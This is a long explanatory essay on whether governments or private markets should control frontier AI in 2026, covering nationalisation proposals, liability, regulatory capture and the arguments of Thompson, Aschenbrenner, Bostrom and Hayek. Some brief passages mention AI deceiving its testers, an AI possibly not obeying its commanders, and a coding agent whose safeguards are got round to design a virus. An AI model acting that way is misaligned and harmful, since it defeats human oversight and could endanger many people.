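# Government or Market Control of Powerful AI

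## What government control and market control mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under market control, the companies that build these models decide what to train, when to release it and whom to sell it to, subject to the same laws as any other business. Under government control, the state makes some or all of those decisions. Most proposals fall between the two, and people who argue about "nationalising" AI often have quite different arrangements in mind.

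In late 2026 a handful of companies build frontier AI. Most are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Private investors fund the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the company's value at about $2 trillion and its computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. In this debate, "private" means owned by investors rather than the state, so a publicly traded company still counts as private.

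Control of these companies became an urgent question in 2026. Early in the year Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War over the military use of Claude. It then withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from the general public, and by the middle of the year the government had directed a temporary restriction on Fable 5, a public version of a later Mythos model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the Fable 5 episode made it clear that nobody had settled who decides on a release. The companies then began to ask for limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the government be able to halt development temporarily, and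 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Congress had passed no new law in the meantime. The November elections gave Democrats both chambers, but Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them.

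### A ladder of control

The table puts the main arrangements in rough order, from the least state control to the most.

| Arrangement | What the state does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law and liability | Courts make a company pay for harm it has caused | A driver sues a carmaker over faulty brakes |
| Disclosure and audits | The law obliges a company to report facts about its business, and outsiders check them | Listed companies publish audited accounts |
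| Licensing or approval before release | Officials must agree before the company may sell | The US Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines |
| State equity stakes and golden shares | The state owns part of the company, or holds a special share that carries a veto | The US government holds a golden share in U.S. Steel |
| Compelled service | The state orders a private company to do particular work | In 2020 the US government ordered General Motors to make ventilators |
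| Single project or outright ownership | The state owns the enterprise, or merges competing developers into one | The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, sells electricity |

Liability can be fault-based or no-fault. Under a fault rule, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under a no-fault rule, they need only show that a defective product caused the harm. The European Union has chosen no-fault liability for software, including AI (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Amodei prefers a fault rule. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as wanting companies to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with regulation as well because liability alone will not ensure safety.

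Disclosure informs officials about AI models without giving them the veto that licensing would. This difference is important in the United States, where an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary early government access to new models but did not require licences.

Of these arrangements, state shareholding has grown fastest. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares, or for rights to acquire them, since the start of President Trump's second term, worth around $30 billion. They include 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and a large investment in the metals company Korea Zinc. The government may also take shares in frontier AI companies. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* cites reports from July 2026 that Altman had discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI, and quotes Trump as being open to a stake in Nvidia, which designs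 most of the chips that AI companies use. A golden share may be worth almost nothing as an investment, but it lets the government block certain decisions. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions proposals to give governments such a veto over AI companies when public safety is at risk.

The order in the table is only approximate. A state with 5% of a company's shares and no votes collects dividends but has no say in decisions, while a licensing agency with no shares can keep a product off the market for years. The same law can also support different levels of control. The Defense Production Act of 1950 provided the authority for both the ventilator order and a 2023 executive order that only required AI developers to hand over safety-test results.

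### Ownership and control can come apart

In the American nuclear sector, government ownership and government control do not always go together. The federal government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, but a contractor employs the staff and runs the laboratory day to day. Constellation Energy, a listed company, owns and runs nuclear power stations, but only under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at each plant and can order a shutdown. Someone who wants public control of AI may therefore not want public ownership, and a government that bought an AI laboratory would still have to decide how closely to direct its staff.

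China shows the same separation on a larger scale. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need than Washington to seize an AI company because it can already steer one through registration rules, procurement, the allocation of computing power and administrative instructions. Seizure might also drive away the engineers who make the company valuable.

Writers on AI policy use "soft nationalisation" to mean a gradual increase in US government control over AI companies through contracts, equity stakes, security rules and legal threats, without full ownership. The reasoning is roughly that a government worried about national security wants things such as early sight of dangerous models, protection of the models against theft, assured use by its armed forces and some say over release. It can get each of these through a separate measure that costs less than buying the company. The US Constitution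 requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic alone, at $2 trillion, would cost more than sixty times what Washington has spent on all 43 of its recent share deals.

The Cairo Review expects government control to increase in stages. The government first uses reporting and testing to learn what the laboratories are doing. It then attaches conditions to training and release. After that, it draws the laboratories into classified work and directs some of their capacity. It seriously considers outright takeover only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs, such as a model crossing a recognised danger threshold, officials learning of a major training run too late, or a Chinese breakthrough. On this view, soft nationalisation was already under way by mid-2026, but formal nationalisation was not close.

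There are two reasons to treat the idea of nationalisation with some care. First, its boundaries are loose. Kalash counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as the beginnings of nationalisation, and by that standard much of American farming and aerospace has been partly nationalised for decades. Second, the obstacles to a full takeover are strong only while officials see AI as more or less like other industries. Frightened governments have found ways around cost and law before. The US government took over the country's railways in December 1917, during the First World War, and gave them back in 1920.

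### The economic terms

A dual-use technology has civilian uses but can also be used in weapons or to cause large-scale harm. Ammonia is one example. Farmers spread it on fields as fertiliser, and Kim recounts that Germany made it in quantity during the First World War to replace the imported saltpetre in its explosives.

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the noise from a restaurant terrace that keeps the neighbours awake. The parties to the transaction have no reason to count it. Suppose that releasing an AI model would earn a company $1 billion but carry a 1% chance of doing $200 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $2 billion, so on average the release leaves society $1 billion worse off. If courts could make the company pay for all the damage, it would expect to lose money and would not release the model. But if the company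 is worth only $50 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected bill is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, and release looks profitable. Liability therefore deters a company worth $2 trillion more than a start-up, provided that a court can trace the harm to the model.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep from people who haven't paid for it. Street lighting is a common example. Published research on AI safety is another, since any competitor can use it and the company that paid for it gets only part of the benefit.

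Externalities and public goods are both sources of market failure, in which free exchange produces a worse result than some feasible alternative. For example, if anglers each take as many fish as they can from a shared lake, they will empty it, even though they would all prefer a lake with fish.

Government failure is harm that arises because officials lack knowledge, serve their own interests or misuse their powers. A small example is a council resurfacing the mayor's street before the busy road by the hospital. One form of government failure is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, as when a taxi commission refuses new licences to protect the drivers who already hold them. The American economist Harold Demsetz pointed to the airline industry, where the federal Civil Aeronautics Board restricted the entry of new carriers, according to Econlib's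 *Harold Demsetz*.

*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture. Sacks argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a giant company can absorb but a small developer of custom models cannot. His description of fixed costs is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the rules would prevent more harm than they cause. Some small models also carry risks, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

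### Why a failure on one side proves nothing about the other

A market failure is not enough to show that the state should take over, because state control would have flaws too. Demsetz (1969) made this point in *Information and Efficiency*, a reply to Kenneth Arrow's argument that even perfectly competitive markets would not produce the ideal amount of invention. Demsetz criticized the "nirvana approach" of calling an existing arrangement inefficient because it falls short of an ideal one. The useful comparison is between arrangements that could actually exist, all of which are flawed.

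Let *M* be the expected harm if private companies keep control, *S* the expected harm from state control as a real government would carry it out, and *C* the losses from changing over. State control is the better choice only if *S* + *C* is smaller than *M*. Proof that markets fail shows that *M* is greater than zero, but not how large *S* or *C* is.

Demsetz thought that people who reason from an ideal make three errors, and Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his names for them. In the "grass is greener" fallacy, a critic sees the flaws of the present system and assumes that the alternative lacks them. For example, someone who sees AI companies rushing might assume that a government ministry would go slowly, but a ministry that feared a Chinese lead could rush just as much. The "free lunch" fallacy ignores the downsides of the remedy,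 such as a useful medicine arriving a year late because its developers had to wait for permission to use a model. The "people could be different" fallacy assumes that the new institution will have better people than the old one, such as officials who don't think about their careers or about winning elections.

The same reasoning applies in reverse. Proof that regulators have blundered shows that *S* is greater than zero but gives no information about *M*. A defender of free markets who stops there assumes that customers can judge a model's dangers, courts can trace harm to its source and executives will give up profit for the sake of strangers. Demsetz himself may have made this mistake. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz's 1967 paper on the origins of private property is a perfect example of the nirvana approach Demsetz condemned two years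 later.

The comparison is hard to make. No government owns and runs a frontier AI developer in the United States, so *S* can't be measured directly and has to be estimated from other technologies and from how governments have used the smaller powers they already hold. The inequality also doesn't specify how to weigh different harms against each other. Two people could agree on the chance that a private company loses control of a model and on the chance that a government uses one to spy on its citizens, and still disagree about which arrangement is worse.

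### Where the positions part

The dispute is partly about whether AI resembles technologies that states have controlled before. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls it a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of private hands. According to the Cairo Review, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because the same chips are used for video games, logistics and medical imaging, and he recommends them to his own family. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control. Whether AI can be controlled like earlier technologies depends largely on whether anyone can separate its dangerous uses from its ordinary ones, and on whether it has a scarce input, as nuclear weapons have enriched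 uranium, through which a state can control the technology.

People also disagree about whether competition makes laboratories safer or more reckless. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers and its competitors copy them. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The two pressures are hard to separate from outside, because a company that delays a model for safety loses ground to its competitors, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

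Another concern is whether states can be trusted with this power. A government that can stop a dangerous release can also punish a company that refuses it a favour. Kalash worries that a state acting as shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once might treat a company it partly owns leniently, or pressure it to change its models' outputs. Supporters of state control answer that executives already hold comparable power and that voters cannot remove them.

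Finally, it is unclear how many actors will have the technology. If many companies and countries can build powerful AI, as Amodei assumes, then taking over a single laboratory leaves the others running, and a rule must cover all of them to be effective. If the cost of computing limits the field to one or two actors, control becomes easier to arrange, but mistakes become far more dangerous because nobody else would have a system strong enough to check whoever controls the technology.

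## The case for state control

People want the state to control frontier AI for different reasons, and their reasons affect how much control they ask for. Someone who fears that a company could rival the army may want the government to make the final decisions on military use, while someone who thinks the public should share in the profits wants the government to own shares. The four most common arguments concern military power, the security of the technology, harm to outsiders, and whether a few executives have the right to decide for everyone.

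### The monopoly of force

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. When Anthropic held out, the government stopped working with the company and designated it a supply-chain risk. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called this an extreme measure, but he thought it followed from what Amodei had been saying about AI. His argument, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published that March, runs roughly like this:

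1. Some weapons are powerful enough to limit what the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
2. AI may become that powerful. Amodei himself compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
3. A company that builds such a technology and keeps the final say over its use has a power base that could rival the US military.
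4. No state will tolerate an independent power of that kind.
5. So either Anthropic leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

This is a prediction about what states will do. Thompson agrees with Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, that elected leaders should direct the military because voters can remove them, but he describes his own argument as "much more basic and brutal". He does not want the outcome he predicts. He would like Anthropic to survive as an American champion, and he wants new laws and stronger oversight to address AI surveillance. He would rather the government held this power than Amodei did, but he would prefer that many people had it, because he thinks the best defence against AI is more AI.

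To argue that states should control powerful AI, and not just that they will, one has to explain why the state's monopoly on force is worth having. The economist Noah Smith gives a reason in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* If a private militia can defeat a government, that government can no longer make laws, keep people safe or carry out what voters chose. This is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. People in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so a company that insists on full control of it is, in effect, asking to own one. Smith thinks that if one company built such AI first, its chief executive would rule the world whether or not he wanted to, and that if several did, their chief executives would be a small group of warlords. Smith is a friend of Amodei and dislikes the administration's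 methods, but he still concludes that the companies must submit to the government.

A government can require a company to submit to its authority without nationalising it. Lockheed Martin's shareholders own the company that builds the F-35 fighter, but the US government decides which countries may buy the aircraft and where American ones fly. The argument rules out a private veto over the use of force, but it doesn't settle whether the companies should be privately or publicly owned.

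The best objection comes from the policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes at length. Ball accepts that a private company probably shouldn't set policy for the military. But two administrations had agreed to Anthropic's terms, and if the government regretted them, it could have cancelled the contract and said why. Instead it threatened to ruin the company, which signaled to every American business that its property is safe only until officials want it. The state's monopoly on force was not in danger either, since OpenAI had agreed to supply models for classified work.

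Smith replies that the dispute is about the state's monopoly of force rather than law or private property, because a state that loses this monopoly can no longer enforce either. This is a good reply if AI is powerful enough to threaten that monopoly. Thompson concedes that in early 2026 it was not. Until it is, the government would give up very little by handling the dispute Ball's way.

Gruber (2026) reports that the journalist Nilay Patel read Thompson's column as a case for fascism, while Gruber himself read it as a case against rule by corporations. Gruber also points out that Congress played no part in the affair. This is a problem for Thompson's argument, which appeals to Congress and the president together, because the demands on Anthropic came from the executive branch alone.

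### Security and command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. In one chapter, Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he argues that start-ups are the wrong institutions to build superintelligence, by which he means AI systems much smarter than people. His premises are these:

1. Superintelligence will decide military contests, and a lead of a few months could be enough.
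2. China will therefore make stealing it a priority. The main target will be a model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief can copy like any other file.
3. A private company probably can't hold out against a major intelligence service. Adequate protection would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of data centres, and some of that only a government can provide.
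4. No chief executive should command such a weapon alone. Courts, constitutional limits and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept American military power in check, and AI companies have nothing comparable.
5. Commercial competition will push companies to rush, and ordinary regulation is too slow for a situation that changes every week.
6. So the government must lead the work, in what he calls "The Project".

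Events had given some support to the premise about command. OpenAI's non-profit board had power over the company, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. About 700 employees threatened to resign, and within five days he was back and the board had new members. OpenAI's founders had worried about personal power for years. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) quotes a 2017 memo in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged Musk not to adopt a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to".

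Aschenbrenner expects The Project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps as a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, so researchers need not be on the government payroll. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the danger had passed, much as Boeing used what it learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He calls his main claim "descriptive", meaning that he expects The Project to happen whether or not it is a good idea, but he also endorses it as the only sane option.

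Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done much better than his political ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared them with events up to May 2026. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that models would improve a great deal if given longer to work on a problem before answering, and that electricity would limit the building of data centres. He also expected the next generation or two of models to master a hard test of graduate-level science. A leading model scored 60% on the test when he wrote, and a later one scored 94%.

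On politics, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a coalition of democracies would form. None of this had happened when Dubach checked, and some policy had moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, for example, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell fairly advanced chips to China in return for a 25% tariff. The deadlines have not passed, so it is too early to call these forecasts wrong.

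Aschenbrenner also expected that around 2026 or 2027 fear would take hold in Washington and officials would ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AI. That has partly come true. In mid-September 2026 Trump announced a new agency called AI Force, which *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes as his response to industry leaders who wanted to slow down. But a new agency falls short of a state project to build superintelligence.

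Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on his forecast about theft. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as expecting key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies believe the companies have sent millions of requests to American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Anthropic separately alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000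 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. China rejects the agencies' accusations.

Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without its weights. On this evidence, Aschenbrenner was right that American advances would leak quickly and on a large scale, though not in the form he feared most. A theft of weights may have gone unnoticed. People have also tried to take secrets from inside the companies. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that prosecutors accused a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of copying over 1,000 confidential files while he secretly worked for two Chinese companies. He pleaded not guilty. In November 2026, US intelligence warned that China was using hacking and honey traps to obtain AI and chip technology, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026).

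The Chinese companies obtained outputs for distillation by posing as ordinary customers, and a government that sold access to its own model would have the same problem. The remedy is to check who the customers are, as the agencies recommended, and private companies can do that themselves.

The main objection to Aschenbrenner is that governments also fail to keep secrets. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Bednar, in *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I*, argues that people credit the US government and its intelligence agencies with almost magical abilities, and that military involvement would probably not stop the theft of AI secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's hardware could also bring Chinese trojan horses into its data centres, and that moving the supply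 chain to the US would take years.

Aschenbrenner can reply that the state only has to do better than a start-up. He admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is close to just hoping for the best. Even a short delay could matter a lot if a lead of months decides the outcome.

It is less clear why the government must lead the laboratories to protect them. Defence contractors already keep secrets under government vetting while remaining private, and Aschenbrenner himself uses Boeing as a comparison. He also assumes that superintelligence will arrive soon, which Kannegieter (2024) thought needed more scrutiny, and that it will obey whoever commands it. If it did not obey, even a government with an excellent chain of command would be in trouble, and Dubach cites experiments since 2024 in which models behaved deceptively.

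### Harm to outsiders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, he argues, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed all the metal and glass from the world, and sooner or later people would have begun destroying cities.

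His argument has this form:

1. If technology keeps advancing, some discovery will eventually make mass destruction cheap and easy.
2. A few people would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". If only one person in ten million belongs to this group, a world of eight billion contains 800 of them.
3. States can't reliably stop individuals before they act, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
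4. So devastation becomes extremely likely, unless governments gain much stronger powers of prevention.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident it doesn't.

The paper covers technology in general, and Smith applies similar reasoning to AI agents. He imagines an angry teenager who gets round the safeguards on a coding agent, has it design a lethal virus and receives a sample in the post from a laboratory. A real laboratory might refuse the order, but developers accept the basic worry. Amodei writes that Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day produce biological weapons that could threaten millions of people.

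Liability can't deal with this, because the damage could far exceed what a company is worth, and a company can't pay more than that. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing 10 million deaths, and each life is valued at $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use when weighing safety rules. The damage would be $100 trillion, and the expected damage $1 trillion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it has an expected loss of only $10 billion, so it has reason to count just a hundredth of the harm. If releasing the model would bring in $50 billion, the company expects to gain $40 billion, while the expected net loss to society as a whole is $950 billion.

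Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because no insurer could pay out $100 trillion, nearly the world's annual output. A larger company helps only a little, since Anthropic, at about $2 trillion, would still take into account only a fiftieth of the harm instead of a hundredth. Liability stops being an adequate deterrent long before the damage reaches Bostrom's threshold, because 10 million deaths is little more than 0.1% of the world's population. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter the attackers either, because by definition they accept ruin.

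Somebody must therefore be able to stop a dangerous model before its release. This is a reason for licensing and inspection. It would be a reason for state ownership only if inspectors could not learn enough from outside, or if the government could not make companies obey them.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns about relying too much on governance. The strongest objection is that full protection against black balls would, as Bostrom accepts, take real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, and a government with that power would itself be a serious danger. Taking over a few companies in California would be much less oppressive, but it would not stop a laboratory in another country or a person who had already downloaded a capable model.

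Supporters can reply that partial measures still help. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the best place to intervene in AI is training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. Most of the world's AI chips sit in fairly few large data centres, where governments could find and monitor them. Once copies of a dangerous model have spread, control becomes almost impossible.

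Barnett's paper also gives a reason not to wait for clearer evidence of danger. He cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 in four years. A government that waits for a disaster might by then be unable to control training. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes limits on training that several countries would agree on and verify. The limits would apply to state laboratories as well as private ones, and the plan would fail if only one country adopted it.

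### Legitimacy and shared gains

Some supporters of public ownership would object to the present arrangement even if the companies were careful. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Frontier AI will affect everyone's work and freedom, and perhaps their survival.
2. A handful of executives and investors make the decisions and stand to collect most of the gains.
3. People should have a say in decisions that affect them this much, and a share of the proceeds.
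4. So the public should own some or all of the industry.

Ackerman, writing in October 2026, focuses on the decisions. He attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which, as he reads it, regulators would step in only if a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He also quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman writes that these people may be building an extinction machine or may be exaggerating to impress investors, and that outsiders have no way to tell which. His reading of the bill is harsh, since setting a threshold for blocking a release doesn't amount to permitting any harm below it. His point about outsiders is fair, but it supports compulsory disclosure at least as well as it supports nationalisation.

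Senator Bernie Sanders puts more weight on the gains. On 2 June 2026 he announced a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the companies would pay in shares, and a public fund would hold them on behalf of ordinary Americans, with voting rights, board seats and dividends. Half of Anthropic at its November value would be worth about $1 trillion, or nearly $3,000 for each American, although the tax would probably lower the share price. The government would not have to buy the shares, but the companies would probably argue in court that the tax takes their property without compensation.

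The idea had unlikely supporters. Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders spoke, and in April he had proposed a public wealth fund. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had been warning other executives for six months that nationalisation was coming.

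Altman has gone further in principle. Futurism quotes him as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Support for the idea therefore extends beyond the industry's opponents, but Altman has an interest here too, because a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by restraining it.

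In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders consider what should happen if the companies fail. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose most of their value within months, and free competitors are not far behind. The companies may therefore never make a lasting profit, even though many people find their products useful. If investors abandon them, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn their research into national laboratories under Congress and run their computing like a water or electricity utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would move to civil-service pay.

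Their condition has not been met. They published in August 2026, and three months later Anthropic completed the record share sale. They also suspect that AI may create nothing for shareholders, whereas the senator expects it to create trillions of dollars. Someone could support both plans, one as public ownership in good times and the other as a rescue in bad times, but the risk to taxpayers is quite different. Lichtenberg describes a stake in companies that burn so much cash as "a bailout in a blazer", and reports internal OpenAI projections of $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029.

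The more serious objection is about who would hold the power. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, wrote in June that nationalisation would speed up the merging of companies and government, and could lead to something like a Chinese social credit system. Some readers of Schneier's blog made a similar complaint from the other side of politics. One asked whether Schneier had really looked at what the current administration was doing.

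Supporters can answer that an independent fund, outside the president's control, could hold the shares and protect the dividends. But the public would have no say in what the companies build unless the fund used its votes, and using them would give others a reason to seek control of it. An ordinary tax on profits would share the gains without this problem, but a company can make its owners extremely rich while reporting losses and paying no such tax. OpenAI, for example, expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Non-voting shares therefore look like a better way to share the money than either a profits tax or nationalisation, but they don't address the complaint that nobody elected Altman or Amodei.

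## The libertarian case against state control

Libertarians believe that people should be free to do as they like with their own lives and property, provided they don't use or threaten force against anyone else. Some oppose state control of AI because they expect officials to back the wrong designs, protect favoured companies or use the technology against their critics. Others think that taking a company from its owners would violate their rights, even if the results were good. Proof that a government could run an AI laboratory well would weaken the first objection but not the second.

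### What a planner would have to know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority should decide how a society uses its resources, or many people should decide separately and compete. He thought the answer depended on who has the relevant knowledge. Experts can gather scientific knowledge in one place. But people also rely on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine that stands idle on Thursdays or a ship that is about to sail half empty. No one has all of this knowledge, it changes every day, and most of it is lost when officials combine it into statistics.

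Hayek used tin to show how people can allocate a scarce resource without a planner. Suppose a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers around the world then use less tin or switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, and hardly any of them need to know why tin became scarcer. The same goes for computing power. If drug companies suddenly want more of it, its price rises. An accountant who was using a large model to sort receipts then switches to a smaller one, and nobody has to decide whether drug research matters more than sorting receipts.

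It is hard to predict which AI designs will succeed. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and a ministry drawing up a national AI plan the next year might sensibly have funded systems that learn by playing games. OpenAI came to spend heavily on ever larger language models, which became the basis of frontier AI. Because the companies made separate bets, nobody had to guess right for the whole country. Uses are even harder to predict. A night nurse may discover that a model catches errors in handover notes, and a shipping clerk may discover that it misreads one port's customs forms, but neither is likely to report this to a ministry.

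This is a strong argument against a single project, whose managers would have to choose the designs and the customers for a whole country. It is weaker against an official who only forbids the release of a dangerous model. That official needs to know whether the model could help someone make a lethal virus, which is a scientific question. Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he added that somebody still has to choose the experts. Prices don't help the official much, because they leave out externalities such as the deaths a terrorist might cause with the model.

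AI companies also do a lot of central planning internally. Hayek called monopoly a halfway house between central planning and competition, and said that few people like it when they see it. Anthropic's computing commitments of nearly $900 billion rest on the judgment of a few executives. But if they have misjudged demand, the company's investors and lenders lose money and other companies carry on.

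### Who benefits from regulation

Hayek's argument applies even to officials who want only to serve the public. George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that an industry generally acquires regulation and shapes it to its own advantage. This became the standard account of regulatory capture. Companies can't lawfully force people to do things, but governments can, so companies try to get governments to use that power for them. Stigler listed four favours they seek. The table gives an airline example of each and what it might look like in AI.

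| Favour | Airlines | A possible version in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Air mail subsidies of $1.5 billion up to 1968, some of it to airlines that carried no mail | Grants towards data centres |
| Control over new competitors | No new long-distance airline after 1938 | A licence to train large models |
| Help with related products | Federal subsidies for airports | Restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |
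| Fixed prices | Fares that needed official approval | A minimum price for access to models |

Companies often prefer rules that keep out new competitors over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it, while such rules keep the gains with existing companies.

Voters let this happen because each of them loses too little to notice. If a licensing rule adds $5 a year to the AI bills of 100 million people, and the extra $500 million goes to five companies, each company gains $100 million, which pays for a lot of lobbying. A customer who spent an afternoon studying the rule would lose time worth more than the money he could hope to save.

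The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Demsetz also used. From 1938 to 1978, its five presidential appointees decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the existing airlines supported the board from the start, and one executive told Congress in 1938 that they wanted protection from "destructive competition". When Stigler wrote, the board had not let in a new trunk airline (a carrier on the main long-distance routes) in 33 years. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, reported that regulation let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100% more than they could have without it.

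Regulators don't have to be corrupt for this to happen. In an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn's explanation. A commission responsible for an industry's performance needs healthy companies to deliver the service, so it gradually comes to identify the public's interest with theirs. An AI agency might do the same with two or three laboratories that the armed forces depended on.

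Kahn later chaired the board and concluded that abolishing it was the only way to help passengers. In *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*, Kahn (1979) wrote that regulated monopoly combines the evils of monopoly with a stifled profit motive. The same problem could arise if AI computing were run like a water company, as Schneier and Sanders want.

Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain the board's abolition, however. If the airlines had acquired their regulator, we would expect them to have kept it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Congress deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade of his article. They also question his evidence. Stigler found that in the early 1930s, states with longer railway journeys allowed heavier trucks. He thought this was because trucks competed with railways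 mainly over short distances, so railways with long routes had less reason to lobby against heavy trucks. But those states may also have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger.

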